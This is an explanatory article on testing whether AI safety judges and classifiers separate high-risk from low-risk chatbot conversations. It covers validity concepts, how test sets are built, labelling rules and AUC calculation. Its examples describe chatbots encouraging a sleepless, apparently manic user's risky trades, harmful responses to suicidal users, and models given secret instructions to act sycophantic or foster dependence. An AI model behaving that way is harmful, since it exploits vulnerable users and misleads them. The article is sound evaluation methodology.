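# Testing whether safety classifiers separate high-risk from low-risk conversations

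## What a conversation rating instrument is and what validating it means

A conversation rating instrument is an automated system that assigns a risk score or label to a conversation between a person and an AI chatbot, or to a single reply in it. The two common kinds are judges, which are general-purpose language models working from written instructions, and classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples for this one task. Developers and researchers use both because chatbots hold far more conversations than people could read. Validating an instrument means showing that its scores track risk, which has to happen before anyone relies on them. A common method is to collect conversations already known to be high-risk or low-risk and check that the high-risk ones score higher. Researchers have documented this practice best in mental-health safety.

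### One conversation, one score

In an invented case, a man writes to a chatbot at three in the morning that he has hardly slept for four days, has never felt better, and has found a pattern in the stock market that nobody else can see. He wants to move his savings before the exchange opens. The chatbot answers that such insight is rare and that he should trust it, and offers to help him draw up the orders.

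A judge receives this transcript and a rubric (the written definitions and instructions for rating). The judge uses the rubric to rate how concerning the chatbot's behaviour is, from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The judge returns a number, say 8, often with a sentence of explanation, such as "The chatbot encouraged a risky financial decision in someone who may be manic."

Researchers use average scores to compare chatbots. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots, scored them on a scale like the one above, and found the least concerning behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the most in Grok 4. A company can also run a judge over live traffic to see whether high scores become more frequent after a model update. Or it can set a threshold, such as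 7, and send every conversation at or above it to a human reviewer. The same error matters more in some of these uses than in others. A judge that scores everything two points too high may not change the ranking of chatbots, but it will send the reviewer many harmless conversations.

### Whose risk the score describes

The score of 8 in the example rates the chatbot's reply. If the chatbot had asked about sleep, advised waiting a week and suggested calling someone he trusts, the score should have been 1 or 2, even though the man would have been in the same state. A different instrument might rate the man's condition, in which case both versions of the conversation should score equally high. "Risk" can mean either, so readers need to check the rubric to know which one a score describes.

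*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) rates the user's risk separately from the chatbot's replies. Its evaluation, MIRROR-Eval, consists of 960 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a language model plays a person in a suicidal crisis and talks to a publicly available chatbot. The judge, GPT-5.4, assigns every user turn one of five severity levels, from no risk to actual suicide action. It labels whether each chatbot turn recognised the risk and, separately, how the chatbot responded to it, using a list of nine harmful and seven protective behaviours.

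A chatbot can notice that someone is in danger and still make things worse. Grok 4.3 scored 85.0% on recognising risk, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained five or more instances of harmful behaviour. An instrument that rated only recognition would have put Grok among the safer systems.

### What it takes to call a score valid

The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, a reference work from the American testing profession, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of test scores. Validity in this sense is a matter of degree, although in everyday speech a test is either valid or not. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) explains that validation therefore means building a case from several sources of evidence, and that no single coefficient is enough to establish validity.

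*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to language-model judges. Researchers typically only correlate a judge's scores with a reference of their choice, which covers just one aspect of validity. Many also treat a judge as validated because an earlier study tested it on a different task. Only a new test can show whether a judge that ranks chatbots correctly on simulated English conversations is also useful for flagging real ones in Malay.

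Health research has a fairly settled vocabulary for the kinds of evidence involved in validation. It comes from COSMIN (COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments), an initiative that began in 2005 because, according to *Measuring what matters in healthcare*, the literature was full of unclear and conflicting terms. COSMIN is best known for its work on patient questionnaires, but *How to select outcome measurement instruments* (Prinsen, Vohra and colleagues, 2016) also applies COSMIN's definitions to clinical rating scales and assessments by health professionals, which closely resemble what a judge produces.

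In these definitions, reliability is the degree to which a measurement is free from measurement error. If the judge scores the sleepless man's conversation ten times and returns 8 on nearly every run, it is reliable in one respect. If its scores range from 3 to 9, a single score means little. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not establish it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models grade student essays, each at least three times, and found that averaging repeated scores made a judge more stable but not more accurate. On a set of Brazilian exam-practice essays, the judges' correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Although each judge was consistent, some were far too harsh or too lenient for a fixed pass mark to work.

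Agreement between different judges has a similar limit. In *Stable Personas* (2026), three language models rated simulated people for signs of ADHD across 3,473 conversations. Their ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper warns that such agreement may come from shared biases.

Content validity is how adequately an instrument's content reflects what it is supposed to measure. For a judge, the content is mainly the rubric. Suppose the rubric lists encouragement of self-harm and false medical advice but omits feeding a manic episode. A judge that follows it faithfully will give the sleepless man's conversation a low score every time, and the fault lies in the definitions. Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee (2024), in *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0*, rank content validity as the most important property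 and advise reviewers not to evaluate an instrument's other properties when there is strong evidence that it lacks content validity.

Criterion validity is agreement with an accepted standard, which COSMIN calls a gold standard. The natural test here is to have clinicians rate the same conversations as the language-model judge. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety evaluation for mental-health chatbots, reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among practising clinicians who used its rubric on simulated conversations, and at least 0.77 between clinicians and language-model judges. This is direct evidence that the judge can stand in for a clinician on similar conversations, provided the clinicians are a good standard. These clinicians had gone through calibration before they rated. Untrained raters might have agreed much less, which would have made them a poorer standard for the judge.

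### Discriminative and discriminant validity

The remaining two terms look almost alike and mean different things.

Discriminative validity, also called known-groups validity, is evidence that scores differ between groups known to differ in what the instrument measures. To test the judge in the example, a researcher might take fifty conversations in which a chatbot encourages someone's mania and fifty in which it responds with care, then check whether the harmful replies score higher.

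Discriminant validity is evidence that a score for one thing is not merely a score for another. The researcher might suspect that the judge is responding to how upset the user sounds. To test this, she would have the same conversations rated for distress alone and check how closely the two sets of scores correlate. If they are nearly interchangeable, the judge may be measuring distress instead of what it was meant to measure.

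*Psychometric properties of the World Health Organization WHOQOL-AGE Scale in Singapore* reports both tests for a quality-of-life questionnaire. To test discriminant validity, the researchers looked for a weak relationship with a different trait, compassion. They predicted a correlation below 0.30 with a compassion scale and found 0.19. For known-groups validity, they looked for a clear difference between groups, predicting that people without chronic illness would score higher than people with a chronic illness. They found a difference of 0.31 standard deviations.

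An instrument can also pass the known-groups test and fail the discriminant one. If every harmful conversation in the researcher's collection has a distraught user and every harmless one a cheerful user, an instrument that measures distress will separate the two groups well, even though it doesn't measure harm.

The literature uses the terms "discriminant validity" and "known-groups validity" loosely. *A systematic review of tools designed for teacher proxy-report*, which follows COSMIN in other respects, puts expected differences between groups under "discriminant and known-groups validity", as if the terms were synonyms. COSMIN's checklist, which Mokkink, de Vet and colleagues (2017) set out in *COSMIN Risk of Bias checklist for systematic reviews of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures*, labels the comparison of subgroups "discriminative or known-groups validity". The 2024 version, which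 Verdoodt, Reijnders and colleagues (2025) reproduce with *Structural Validity, Reliability, Measurement Invariance, and Construct Validity*, keeps the label. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two terms in *Psychometric properties of patient-reported outcome measures for health-related quality of life*, a review of questionnaires for patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They explain that in COSMIN terminology a known-groups comparison is one form of hypothesis testing for construct validity, which checks whether scores behave as they should if the instrument measures what it claims to. Discriminant validity means that scores are not strongly associated with measures of different constructs. They do not count evidence for one as evidence for the other.

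Researchers who treat the comparison as a hypothesis test should state their hypothesis before collecting the data, and should predict the size of the difference as well as its direction. Xie and colleagues lowered their confidence in the evidence because many studies had not done this. For a conversation judge, "harmful conversations will score higher than harmless ones" is a very weak prediction, since almost any instrument with some connection to the subject would satisfy it.

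Discriminant validity is harder to test in conversations than in the Singapore example because distress and danger are correlated in real life. A correlation of zero between their scores would be suspicious. *Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026) addresses a similar problem in an automated grader of student transcripts by including some learners who were strong in one skill and weak in another, and others whose skills were all at one level. The grader had to score the skills as distinct in the first group and correlated in the second. The equivalent test for a risk judge would compare a calm user who receives dangerous help with a grieving user who receives good support.

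This kind of check matters most for judges that return several scores at once. Sunkavalli found that sub-scores from a single call reflected a shared overall impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. Scoring each dimension in a separate call halved the effect. It remained unclear whether the models show a stronger halo effect than trained human graders.

### What agreement on a rubric can support

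MIRROR-Eval shows how easily one kind of evidence could be mistaken for another. Liao and colleagues describe, under the heading of human validation, a study in which six clinical and domain professionals read the rubric's definitions and marked each one "agree" or "disagree". The 24 definitions covered five levels of user risk, three degrees of recognition by the chatbot, and sixteen behaviours. A definition's content validity index is the share of experts who agree with it, and a component's index is the average across its definitions. The averages were 0.90 for user risk, 0.94 for recognition and 0.95 for behaviours, all at or above the customary threshold of 0.90.

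Two definitions scored below the 0.80 threshold for single items. Four of the six experts accepted "early signs" as a level of user risk, and four accepted "substituting professional care" as a harmful behaviour. With a panel this small, one dissenter lowers an item's score to 0.83 and a second takes it below the threshold. Liao and colleagues attribute the disagreement over "early signs" to a real ambiguity about where ordinary distress ends and early warning of a crisis begins, and they revised the rubric after the experts' feedback.

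The experts' votes on the listed definitions are respectable evidence of content validity, though such votes are a poor way to discover harmful behaviours missing from the list. They are not evidence of how well GPT-5.4, the judge, applies the definitions. The experts voted independently of the judge's ratings, so the three averages would have been the same if the judge had labelled the transcripts at random. The averages therefore cannot show that the judge separates harmful conversations from harmless ones, or that a clinician reading the same transcript would choose the same labels. Conversely, a judge could separate the two groups perfectly while using a rubric that half the profession rejects.

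### The test in outline

In a known-groups test of a rating instrument, researchers first assemble a high-risk and a low-risk group of conversations by writing, simulating or selecting them. They then run the instrument on every conversation without giving it the group labels, and compare the two groups' scores.

Suppose five conversations with harmful replies score 9, 8, 8, 7 and 5, and five with good replies score 1, 1, 2, 3 and 6. Pairing each harmful conversation with each good one gives 25 pairs, and the harmful conversation scores higher in 24 of them. Researchers usually report that share, here 0.96, as the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

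The source of the labels determines which kind of validity an AUC tests. COSMIN's checklist accepts the AUC as a statistic for criterion validity, where a gold standard supplies the labels. If psychiatrists read each transcript and classified it by its content, the AUC measures agreement with psychiatrists. If the labels instead record what each conversation was written to show, the AUC is a known-groups result and depends on the assumption that the conversations differ as intended.

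The groups must also differ in whatever the instrument rates. Suppose a judge rates chatbot behaviour on a test set where the "high-risk" users are suicidal and the "low-risk" users are asking about recipes. If the chatbot responded well throughout, a perfect judge would give both groups a 1 and appear to fail. A judge that separated them would be rating the user's risk instead of the chatbot's behaviour. Liao and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem in their own data. Companion apps received many more harmful labels when the simulated user had moved from suicidal thoughts to an explicit plan. They caution that part of the increase may reflect the judge's sensitivity to more explicit crisis content rather than a change in how the chatbots behaved.

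## How sets of high-risk and low-risk conversations are built

A known-groups test is only as good as its curated set, the high-risk and low-risk conversations assembled for it. Researchers build these sets in five main ways. They instruct a model to write a risky and a safe version of a conversation, simulate users with assigned risk levels, have experts label existing text, write matched pairs, or compare a model told to misbehave with an ordinary one. The methods get their labels from different sources, and those labels can be wrong in different ways.

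### Instructing a model to write both versions

A researcher picks a behaviour, such as encouraging a risky plan, gives a language model a user's message, and asks for one reply that shows the behaviour strongly and another that doesn't show it at all. Each reply gets its label from the instruction that produced it, so nobody has to read the replies before the test begins, and a large set takes little work to build. Weilnhammer and colleagues built a set this way, asking Grok-4 for replies that would score 1 or 10 on each dimension of their judge's rubric.

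The label is wrong whenever the model fails to do as instructed. A model with strong safeguards may write a milder reply than the harmful one requested, and that reply is still labeled high-risk. Subtle cases are harder to get right than blatant ones. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark with labels generated by a language model, includes responses written to fall close to the line between safe and unsafe. Ten people judged each response in a sample, and the majority agreed with the benchmark's label for 82.7% of the responses. The remaining 17.3% includes ties.

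### Simulating users with assigned risk levels

A language model can play a person whose written profile includes a risk level and talk to a chatbot for several turns. The conversation is then labeled with that risk level, but the simulated person may never show the risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), a validation study of VERA-MH, found that clinicians' ratings matched the assigned suicide risk only 71.6% of the time. When they differed, the clinicians usually rated the risk lower. Since the profile describes only the user, it also can't provide labels for testing an instrument that rates the chatbot.

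### Having experts label existing text

Experts can also label text that real people wrote. In *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), four mental-health professionals assigned each Reddit post one or more of seven crisis types, such as active suicidal ideation or domestic violence, or marked it as no crisis. The forum a post came from did not determine its label, so a post from a suicide forum could be marked as no crisis.

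These labels rest on clinical judgement, so they reflect clinicians' mistakes and disagreements. For most of the project, a single expert labelled each post. Byun and colleagues later asked a psychologist to review 131 of the 600 test posts because GPT and Claude models had labelled them differently from the expert. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but the corrections can raise the models' measured accuracy and not lower it, and any mistakes that the expert and the models share stay in the set.

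Expert labels can also describe a whole conversation when a test needs labels for the chatbot's replies. In the safety dataset *Aegis2.0* (2025), at least three annotators rated each dialogue as a whole, so a dialogue could be labelled unsafe because the user asked for something dangerous, even if the chatbot refused. Testing a classifier of chatbot replies against these labels would count it as wrong when it correctly marked such a refusal as safe. The researchers therefore had a panel of language models decide whether the reply itself was harmful in every dialogue that people had marked unsafe.

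### Writing matched pairs

A matched pair consists of a risky conversation and a harmless one on the same topic and of the same length, so a classifier can't tell them apart by topic or length. For *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) generated 600 such pairs. They gave every session eight user turns and labeled it according to the template used to generate it.

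The twin may keep some of the risk, which makes its label false. Suppose the twin of the sleepless man who wants to move his savings is a rested man selling shares to buy a house. If the rested man still plans to put everything into one stock on a hunch, a judge may be right to give the chatbot's encouragement a high risk score. The rewriting may also introduce a difference unrelated to risk. The labels are then correct, but the two conversations no longer differ only in risk.

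### Comparing a misbehaving model with an ordinary one

Researchers can also give one copy of a model secret instructions to misbehave and leave another copy unchanged. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used this method to validate *Bloom*, an evaluation tool from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Bloom takes a description of a behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, runs them with the model under test, and has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10.

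The researchers used system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) to give Claude models ten different quirks, one at a time. A model altered on purpose for study is called a model organism. For each quirk, the researchers generated 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the unaltered one, and ran the comparison three times. They hid the system prompt from the judge and the model that played the user. They measured the share of conversations that scored 7 or more.

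The altered model scored clearly higher for nine of the ten quirks, all except self-promotion. The researchers read the self-promotion transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. The judge's scores were correct, and the assumption that the two models would differ was wrong.

This method labels the model as a whole, and the label does not fit every conversation the model has. A chart in Anthropic's announcement shows that the model told to defer to users did so in only about 44% of its conversations, and the ordinary model almost never did. If those figures were exact and someone reused the transcripts as a curated set, marking all 50 conversations from the altered model high-risk, 28 of those labels would be false. A perfect judge would score those 28 as low as the ordinary conversations, so its AUC, with ties counted as half, would be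 0.44 + 0.56/2 = 0.72. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing rates between models.

The result also depends on the model that plays the user. One quirk made the target increasingly peppy as the conversation went on. The altered and ordinary models differed on this quirk by about one point when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six points when other models did. The judge was the same throughout, so a poor result in this kind of test may reflect conversations that never elicited the behaviour.

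Gupta and colleagues also tested how well judges score individual transcripts, which separating two models does not establish. They scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of eleven judge models. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's chart, it was 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest judge. The two Claude judges had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's prompt by studying those models' mistakes. Opus 4.1 agreed with the human scores most consistently at the top and bottom of the scale.

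### Microsoft's study from specification to flag rate

Many sets combine these methods. A Microsoft study from November 2026 is a useful example because it documents every step, from the definitions to the behaviour of the finished detectors on real conversations. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, start from the view that psychological harm depends on the person and may build up over many exchanges, so no single reply can be labelled harmful with confidence. They look instead for eight observable chatbot behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm. Four of them are claims that a chatbot makes about itself: that it is conscious, has lived a human life, has a physical body, or feels emotions. The other four concern the relationship with the user:

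- asking the user to stay or return for the chatbot's own sake
- presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships
- promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence
- helping the user to violate someone else's privacy

For each behaviour, the researchers settled on a written specification with a definition, exceptions and examples. A software framework turned each specification into 700 single messages and 300 multi-turn scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour. The researchers left out prompts that asked for role-play or creative writing and ran the rest on the chatbots Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

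A language model, GPT-5.4.2, labelled the replies after they were generated, because a provocative message does not guarantee a bad reply. It judged each reply three times on each of the eight behaviours, and the majority answer became the label. All three answers agreed for 86.8% of the labels. GPT-5.4.2 did not reliably return judgments on privacy violations, so DeepSeek judged that behaviour instead, and GPT-5.4.2 replaced DeepSeek among the chatbots under test.

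The finished set contains 47,062 replies and 373,873 labels. Just 2.7% of the labels are positive, because each prompt targeted only one of the eight behaviours and often failed to provoke it.

One human annotator then checked 2,959 of the model's labels on 644 replies, using the same specifications, and agreed with 92.4% of them. Agreement on individual behaviours ranged from 83.1% to 98.9%. The researchers selected the sample to include enough positives. High agreement on a random sample would have meant little, because a labeller that always answered "no" would have agreed with about 97% of the model's labels. Since the sample was not random, 92.4% is not an estimate of the labels' accuracy across the whole set. Only one person checked the labels, so it is unknown how often two people would agree.

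Akpinar and colleagues used the set to compare four detectors. Two of them, a linear model and a small neural network, classify replies from a numerical representation of the text. The third is a language-model judge that repeats the labelling procedure. The fourth, a cascade, uses the linear model to screen replies and flags a behaviour only if the judge confirms it.

The table below gives the detectors' results on human-labelled replies held back for the final test, averaged over the eight behaviours. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of true cases it finds, and F1 combines the two. The last two columns give the share of replies that each detector flagged for at least one of the behaviours in two collections of real conversations. WildChat contains general exchanges with older GPT models, and DelusionEval contains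 conversations that show signs of delusional thinking.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flagged in WildChat | Flagged in DelusionEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.763 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| Neural network | 0.796 | 0.709 | 0.708 | 3.8% | 32.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.801 | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.4% | 21.5% |
| Cascade | 0.860 | 0.761 | 0.791 | 1.5% | 14.9% |

The detectors have fairly similar F1 scores on the held-back replies, between 0.71 and 0.79, but they flag very different numbers of replies in real conversations. The neural network flagged more than nine times as many WildChat replies as the judge did, and the linear model flagged two and a half times as many DelusionEval replies as the cascade. A company that chose between them on F1 alone would have had little idea how many alerts to expect.

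Neither collection has labels for the eight behaviours, so the flag rates alone can't show which detector is right. The researchers reviewed every flag by hand in a small public portion of DelusionEval, which gives a partial answer. Precision there was 65.6% for the linear model, 67.9% for the neural network, 88.4% for the judge and 96.6% for the cascade, so many of the classifiers' extra flags were evidently false alarms. The researchers reviewed only what the detectors had flagged, so the number of true cases each detector missed is unknown.

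The cascade can flag only what its judge confirms, so it should never flag more than the judge alone. But on WildChat it flagged almost four times as much, which suggests that the judge did not run in quite the same way in both cases.

Akpinar and colleagues also ran the detectors on excerpts from Replika, a companion chatbot. The judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body, and 77.1% of those contained actions narrated between asterisks, as in role-play. The trained classifiers flagged far fewer replies, probably partly because the researchers had excluded role-play from the training data. The test set came from the same prompts and also lacked role-play, so it could not have revealed this disagreement. The researchers leave open whether the judge recognised real claims or mistook fiction for them.

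### When one rubric writes, labels and scores the cases

In the Microsoft study, GPT-5.4.2 generated the prompts, labelled most of the replies and was then tested as a detector, all under one set of specifications. The human labels in the final test make the evaluation less circular, since it is harder for a model to match a person's labels than its own. But the person worked from the same specifications, so the test can show that people and models apply the definitions alike, but not that the definitions pick out what is dangerous. Akpinar and colleagues treat that as a separate question, to be settled by following what happens to users.

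The test is more circular when no person labels the conversations. For example, a rubric might define "fostering dependence" as expressing warmth more than once. One model uses it to write effusive replies for the high-risk group and curt ones for the low-risk group. Another model scores the replies with the same rubric, giving every effusive reply a 10 and every curt reply a 1. The AUC is a perfect 1.0, but this shows only that the two models apply the rubric the same way. A psychiatrist might find the effusive replies harmless and worry about the curt ones.

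Using models from different companies to write and score the replies helps only a little. It reduces the chance that the judge responds to its own style of writing, but both models still use the same rubric. In the test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, Grok-4 wrote the replies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them, both using the same descriptions of each dimension.

Instructed generation is still defensible because it fixes the label before anyone's opinion of the finished text can influence it. It also lets researchers change one thing at a time. Weilnhammer and colleagues had Grok-4 write its high-risk and low-risk replies to the same opening messages, so differences between users could not explain a difference in scores. They describe this as a test of whether the judge is sensitive to a causal manipulation, meaning whether its scores change when researchers deliberately change how risky the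 replies are.

Instructed replies are a good test of whether a judge responds to what its rubric describes, and a judge that fails such a test has a serious problem. However, someone who tests a thermometer by heating water has independent grounds for believing that the water is hotter, whereas the only ground for believing that an instructed reply is riskier is the description that the judge also uses. Whether the rubric describes risk therefore has to be checked by people who have not been given the rubric, or against later outcomes. An instruction may also change more than the intended trait. For example, a model asked for the most manipulative reply possible may also make it longer, more emotional and worse in several other respects.

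### How the labelling rule moves borderline cases

When several people label each conversation, researchers need a rule for combining their votes into one label. The choice of rule affects a substantial share of cases. For *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of crisis support, three raters judged chatbot replies against a list of criteria and disagreed on 25% of the judgments. The clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues split two to one on almost exactly the same share of their ratings. Both projects used the majority's answer.

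*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, July 2026) used a different rule to test a safety system for multi-turn conversations. Five psychologists labelled 662 simulated conversations, and three or five of them read each one. A conversation counted as high-risk if at least one psychologist saw risk in at least one of the user's messages. The psychologists were also told to put safety first in ambiguous cases. Under these rules, 499 conversations counted as high-risk and 163 as safe. The researchers chose this approach because a missed risk could lead to a death, and because they considered disagreement between clinicians a normal feature of risk assessment that should not be settled by a vote.

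An invented example shows what the rule does to a result. Three psychologists read ten conversations, and a judge scores the same ten:

- Three conversations receive three votes for "risk", and the judge scores them 9, 8 and 8.
- One receives two votes and scores 6.
- Two receive one vote each and score 5 and 3.
- Four receive no votes and score 4, 2, 1 and 1.

The judge flags every conversation with a score of 5 or above. Sensitivity is the share of high-risk conversations it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of low-risk ones it flags.

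| Labelling rule | High-risk | Low-risk | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any psychologist saw risk | 6 | 4 | 83% | 0% | 0.96 |
| Majority saw risk | 4 | 6 | 100% | 17% | 1.00 |
| Unanimous cases only | 3 | 4 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

The judge's scores are the same in every row. The conversation that scored 5 is a correct flag under the any-psychologist rule and a false alarm under the majority rule. The one that scored 3 is a missed case or a correct pass, depending on the rule. Keeping only unanimous cases gives a perfect result because it drops the three conversations on which the psychologists disagreed. Requiring unanimity can remove a large part of a set. When Byun and colleagues used three language models to label training posts, 3,058 posts remained if all three had to agree, compared with 4,181 if two were enough.

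Under the any-annotator rule, a conversation's label also depends on how many people read it. If each psychologist has an independent 10% chance of seeing risk in a borderline conversation, three readers will make it high-risk 27% of the time and five readers 41%. In the study by Areias and colleagues, a borderline conversation with five readers was therefore more likely to end up in the high-risk group than an equally borderline one with three. Length has a similar effect, because each additional message gives the readers another chance to see risk.

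Majority voting has its own drawback, because it can erase differences between groups of annotators. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups among its annotators considered some content unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. It isn't always clear, though, that a split vote reflects a real difference. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, points out that when three annotators split two to one, they may have different thresholds, or one may have misread the post.

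The instructions given to annotators can change the labels of borderline cases as much as the voting rule does. Byun and colleagues told their experts to withhold a crisis label unless the signs were clear, while Areias and colleagues gave the opposite advice. A message of vague hopelessness could therefore be labeled as no crisis in one set and high-risk in the other, and a judge that gave it the same rating in both would be marked wrong in one. Publishing the individual votes alongside the final labels would at least let readers recalculate results under a different voting rule.

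## What the area under the ROC curve measures

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes in one number how well scores separate high-risk from low-risk conversations. An AUC of 1 means every high-risk conversation scored above every low-risk one. Random scores give 0.5 on average. A value well below 0.5 means low-risk conversations tend to score above high-risk ones, perhaps because someone reversed the scale.

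### From a sliding threshold to a curve

Suppose a judge rates ten conversations from 1 to 10. The five high-risk ones score 10, 10, 9, 7 and 4, and the five low-risk ones score 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. A threshold above 10 flags nothing. Lowering it flags more of the high-risk conversations, but eventually flags low-risk ones too, which are false alarms.

| Threshold | High-risk flagged | Low-risk flagged | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
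|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots each of these rows as a point, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis, and joins the points with straight lines. The name comes from signal detection theory. Each high-risk conversation that the threshold reaches moves the curve up by a fifth, and each low-risk conversation moves it right by a fifth. At a score of 4, the threshold reaches one conversation of each kind at once, so the curve moves diagonally.

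The area under the curve divides into three strips. Between false-positive rates of 0 and 0.2, the curve is 0.6 high, which gives an area of 0.12. Between 0.2 and 0.4, it climbs from 0.8 to 1.0, which gives 0.18. From 0.4 onward, it stays at 1.0, which gives 0.60. The total area is 0.90.

### The same area as a share of pairs

The area equals the share of pairs in which the high-risk conversation scores higher, with ties counted as half:

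AUC = P(high-risk score > low-risk score) + ½ P(tie)

Five high-risk and five low-risk conversations make 25 pairs. A pair is a win if the high-risk conversation has the higher score. The two high-risk 10s and the 9 are higher than all five low-risk scores, which gives 15 wins. The 7 is higher than four of them, and the 4 is higher than three and ties with the low-risk 4. That makes 22 wins, one tie and two losses, both to the low-risk conversation that scored 8. The tie counts as half a win, so the AUC is 22.5/25 = 0.90.

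The two calculations agree because the plot divides into a grid with a column for each low-risk conversation and a row for each high-risk one, so each cell represents one pair. The cells under the curve are the pairs in which the high-risk conversation scored higher, and the diagonal step cuts the tied pair's cell in half.

The number of pairs in which the high-risk conversation scores higher than the low-risk one, with each tie counted as half, is the Mann–Whitney U statistic. It comes from a standard test of whether one group tends to score higher than another, and statisticians knew it before they applied it to ROC curves. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the AUC as U divided by the total number of pairs.

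*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains the AUC to radiologists through an experiment in which a reader sees one scan from a sick patient and one from a healthy patient, and says which is which. The share of correct answers over many such pairs measures the same quantity as the AUC from rating scans one at a time, whatever the shape of the score distributions.

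An AUC of 0.90 therefore means that the judge would score the riskier conversation higher in nine out of ten random pairs. The share of conversations it classifies correctly is a separate measure that depends on the threshold, and no threshold in the table gets more than eight of the ten right.

### Ties, coarse scales and missing scores

A judge that returns whole numbers from 1 to 10 will produce many ties, and software does not always count them as half. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) describes three ways to handle ties: use the most favourable order, the least favourable order, or the average. It reports that plotting tools normally use the average or the least favourable order. With one tie among 25 pairs, the AUC ranges only from 0.88 to 0.92, depending on the choice.

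How ties are counted matters far more when an instrument returns only yes or no. Suppose the judge reported only whether a conversation scored 7 or above. It would flag four of the high-risk conversations and one of the low-risk ones. Of the 25 pairs, 16 would be wins, one a loss and eight ties. The AUC would be 20/25 = 0.80 if each tie counted as half a win, 0.64 if every tie counted as a loss, and 0.96 if every tie counted as a win.

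For a yes-or-no flag, the AUC is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which are both 0.80 here. *Immune Centroids Oversampling Method for Binary Classification* computes the AUC with an equivalent formula, (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate)/2. A published AUC may therefore describe performance at one threshold rather than across the full range of scores, and readers need to know which before they compare two instruments.

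The judge read the same conversations and formed the same ratings, so the drop from 0.90 to 0.80 comes entirely from discarding detail. A scale with five or more grades usually loses much less. Hanley and McNeil analysed one reader's ratings of CT images from 109 patients on a five-point scale. Joining the ROC points with straight lines gave an area of 0.893, and fitting a smooth curve to the same ratings gave 0.911. They explain that a coarse scale tends to make the straight-line area too small.

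A coarser scale can also raise the AUC. If the judge's scale combined 7 and 8 into one grade, the high-risk conversation scored 7 would tie with the low-risk conversation scored 8 instead of ranking below it, and the AUC would rise to 0.92. A difference of a few hundredths between a ten-point judge and a hundred-point judge may therefore come only from their scales.

Language models sometimes fail to return a rating on sensitive material, as GPT-5.4.2 did with privacy violations in the study by Akpinar and colleagues. If the judge in the example refuses to rate one of the two conversations that scored 10, dropping that conversation leaves 20 pairs and an AUC of 0.875. Ranking it lowest instead, as a monitoring system would in effect do if it skipped unscored conversations, lowers the AUC to 0.70. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a report omits the number of refusals.

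### What an AUC of 0.90 leaves open

If we replace every score s with 9 + s/10, a 10 stays at 10, a 4 becomes 9.4 and a 1 becomes 9.1. The order doesn't change, so there are still 22 wins and one tie, and the AUC is still 0.90. But a team that flags every conversation scoring 7 or above now flags all ten instead of five.

Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 among 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, so the model would still discriminate well, but its calibration would be terrible. Doctors relying on it would advise against advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk. For a judge that scores from 1 to 10, calibration matters only if someone reads an 8 as an 80% chance of harm, and the AUC would not justify that reading.

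The AUC measures how well the scores rank one particular group of conversations above another. Whether a threshold is good depends on how many false alarms a team can tolerate for each case it catches, and on how common high-risk conversations are where the classifier will be used.

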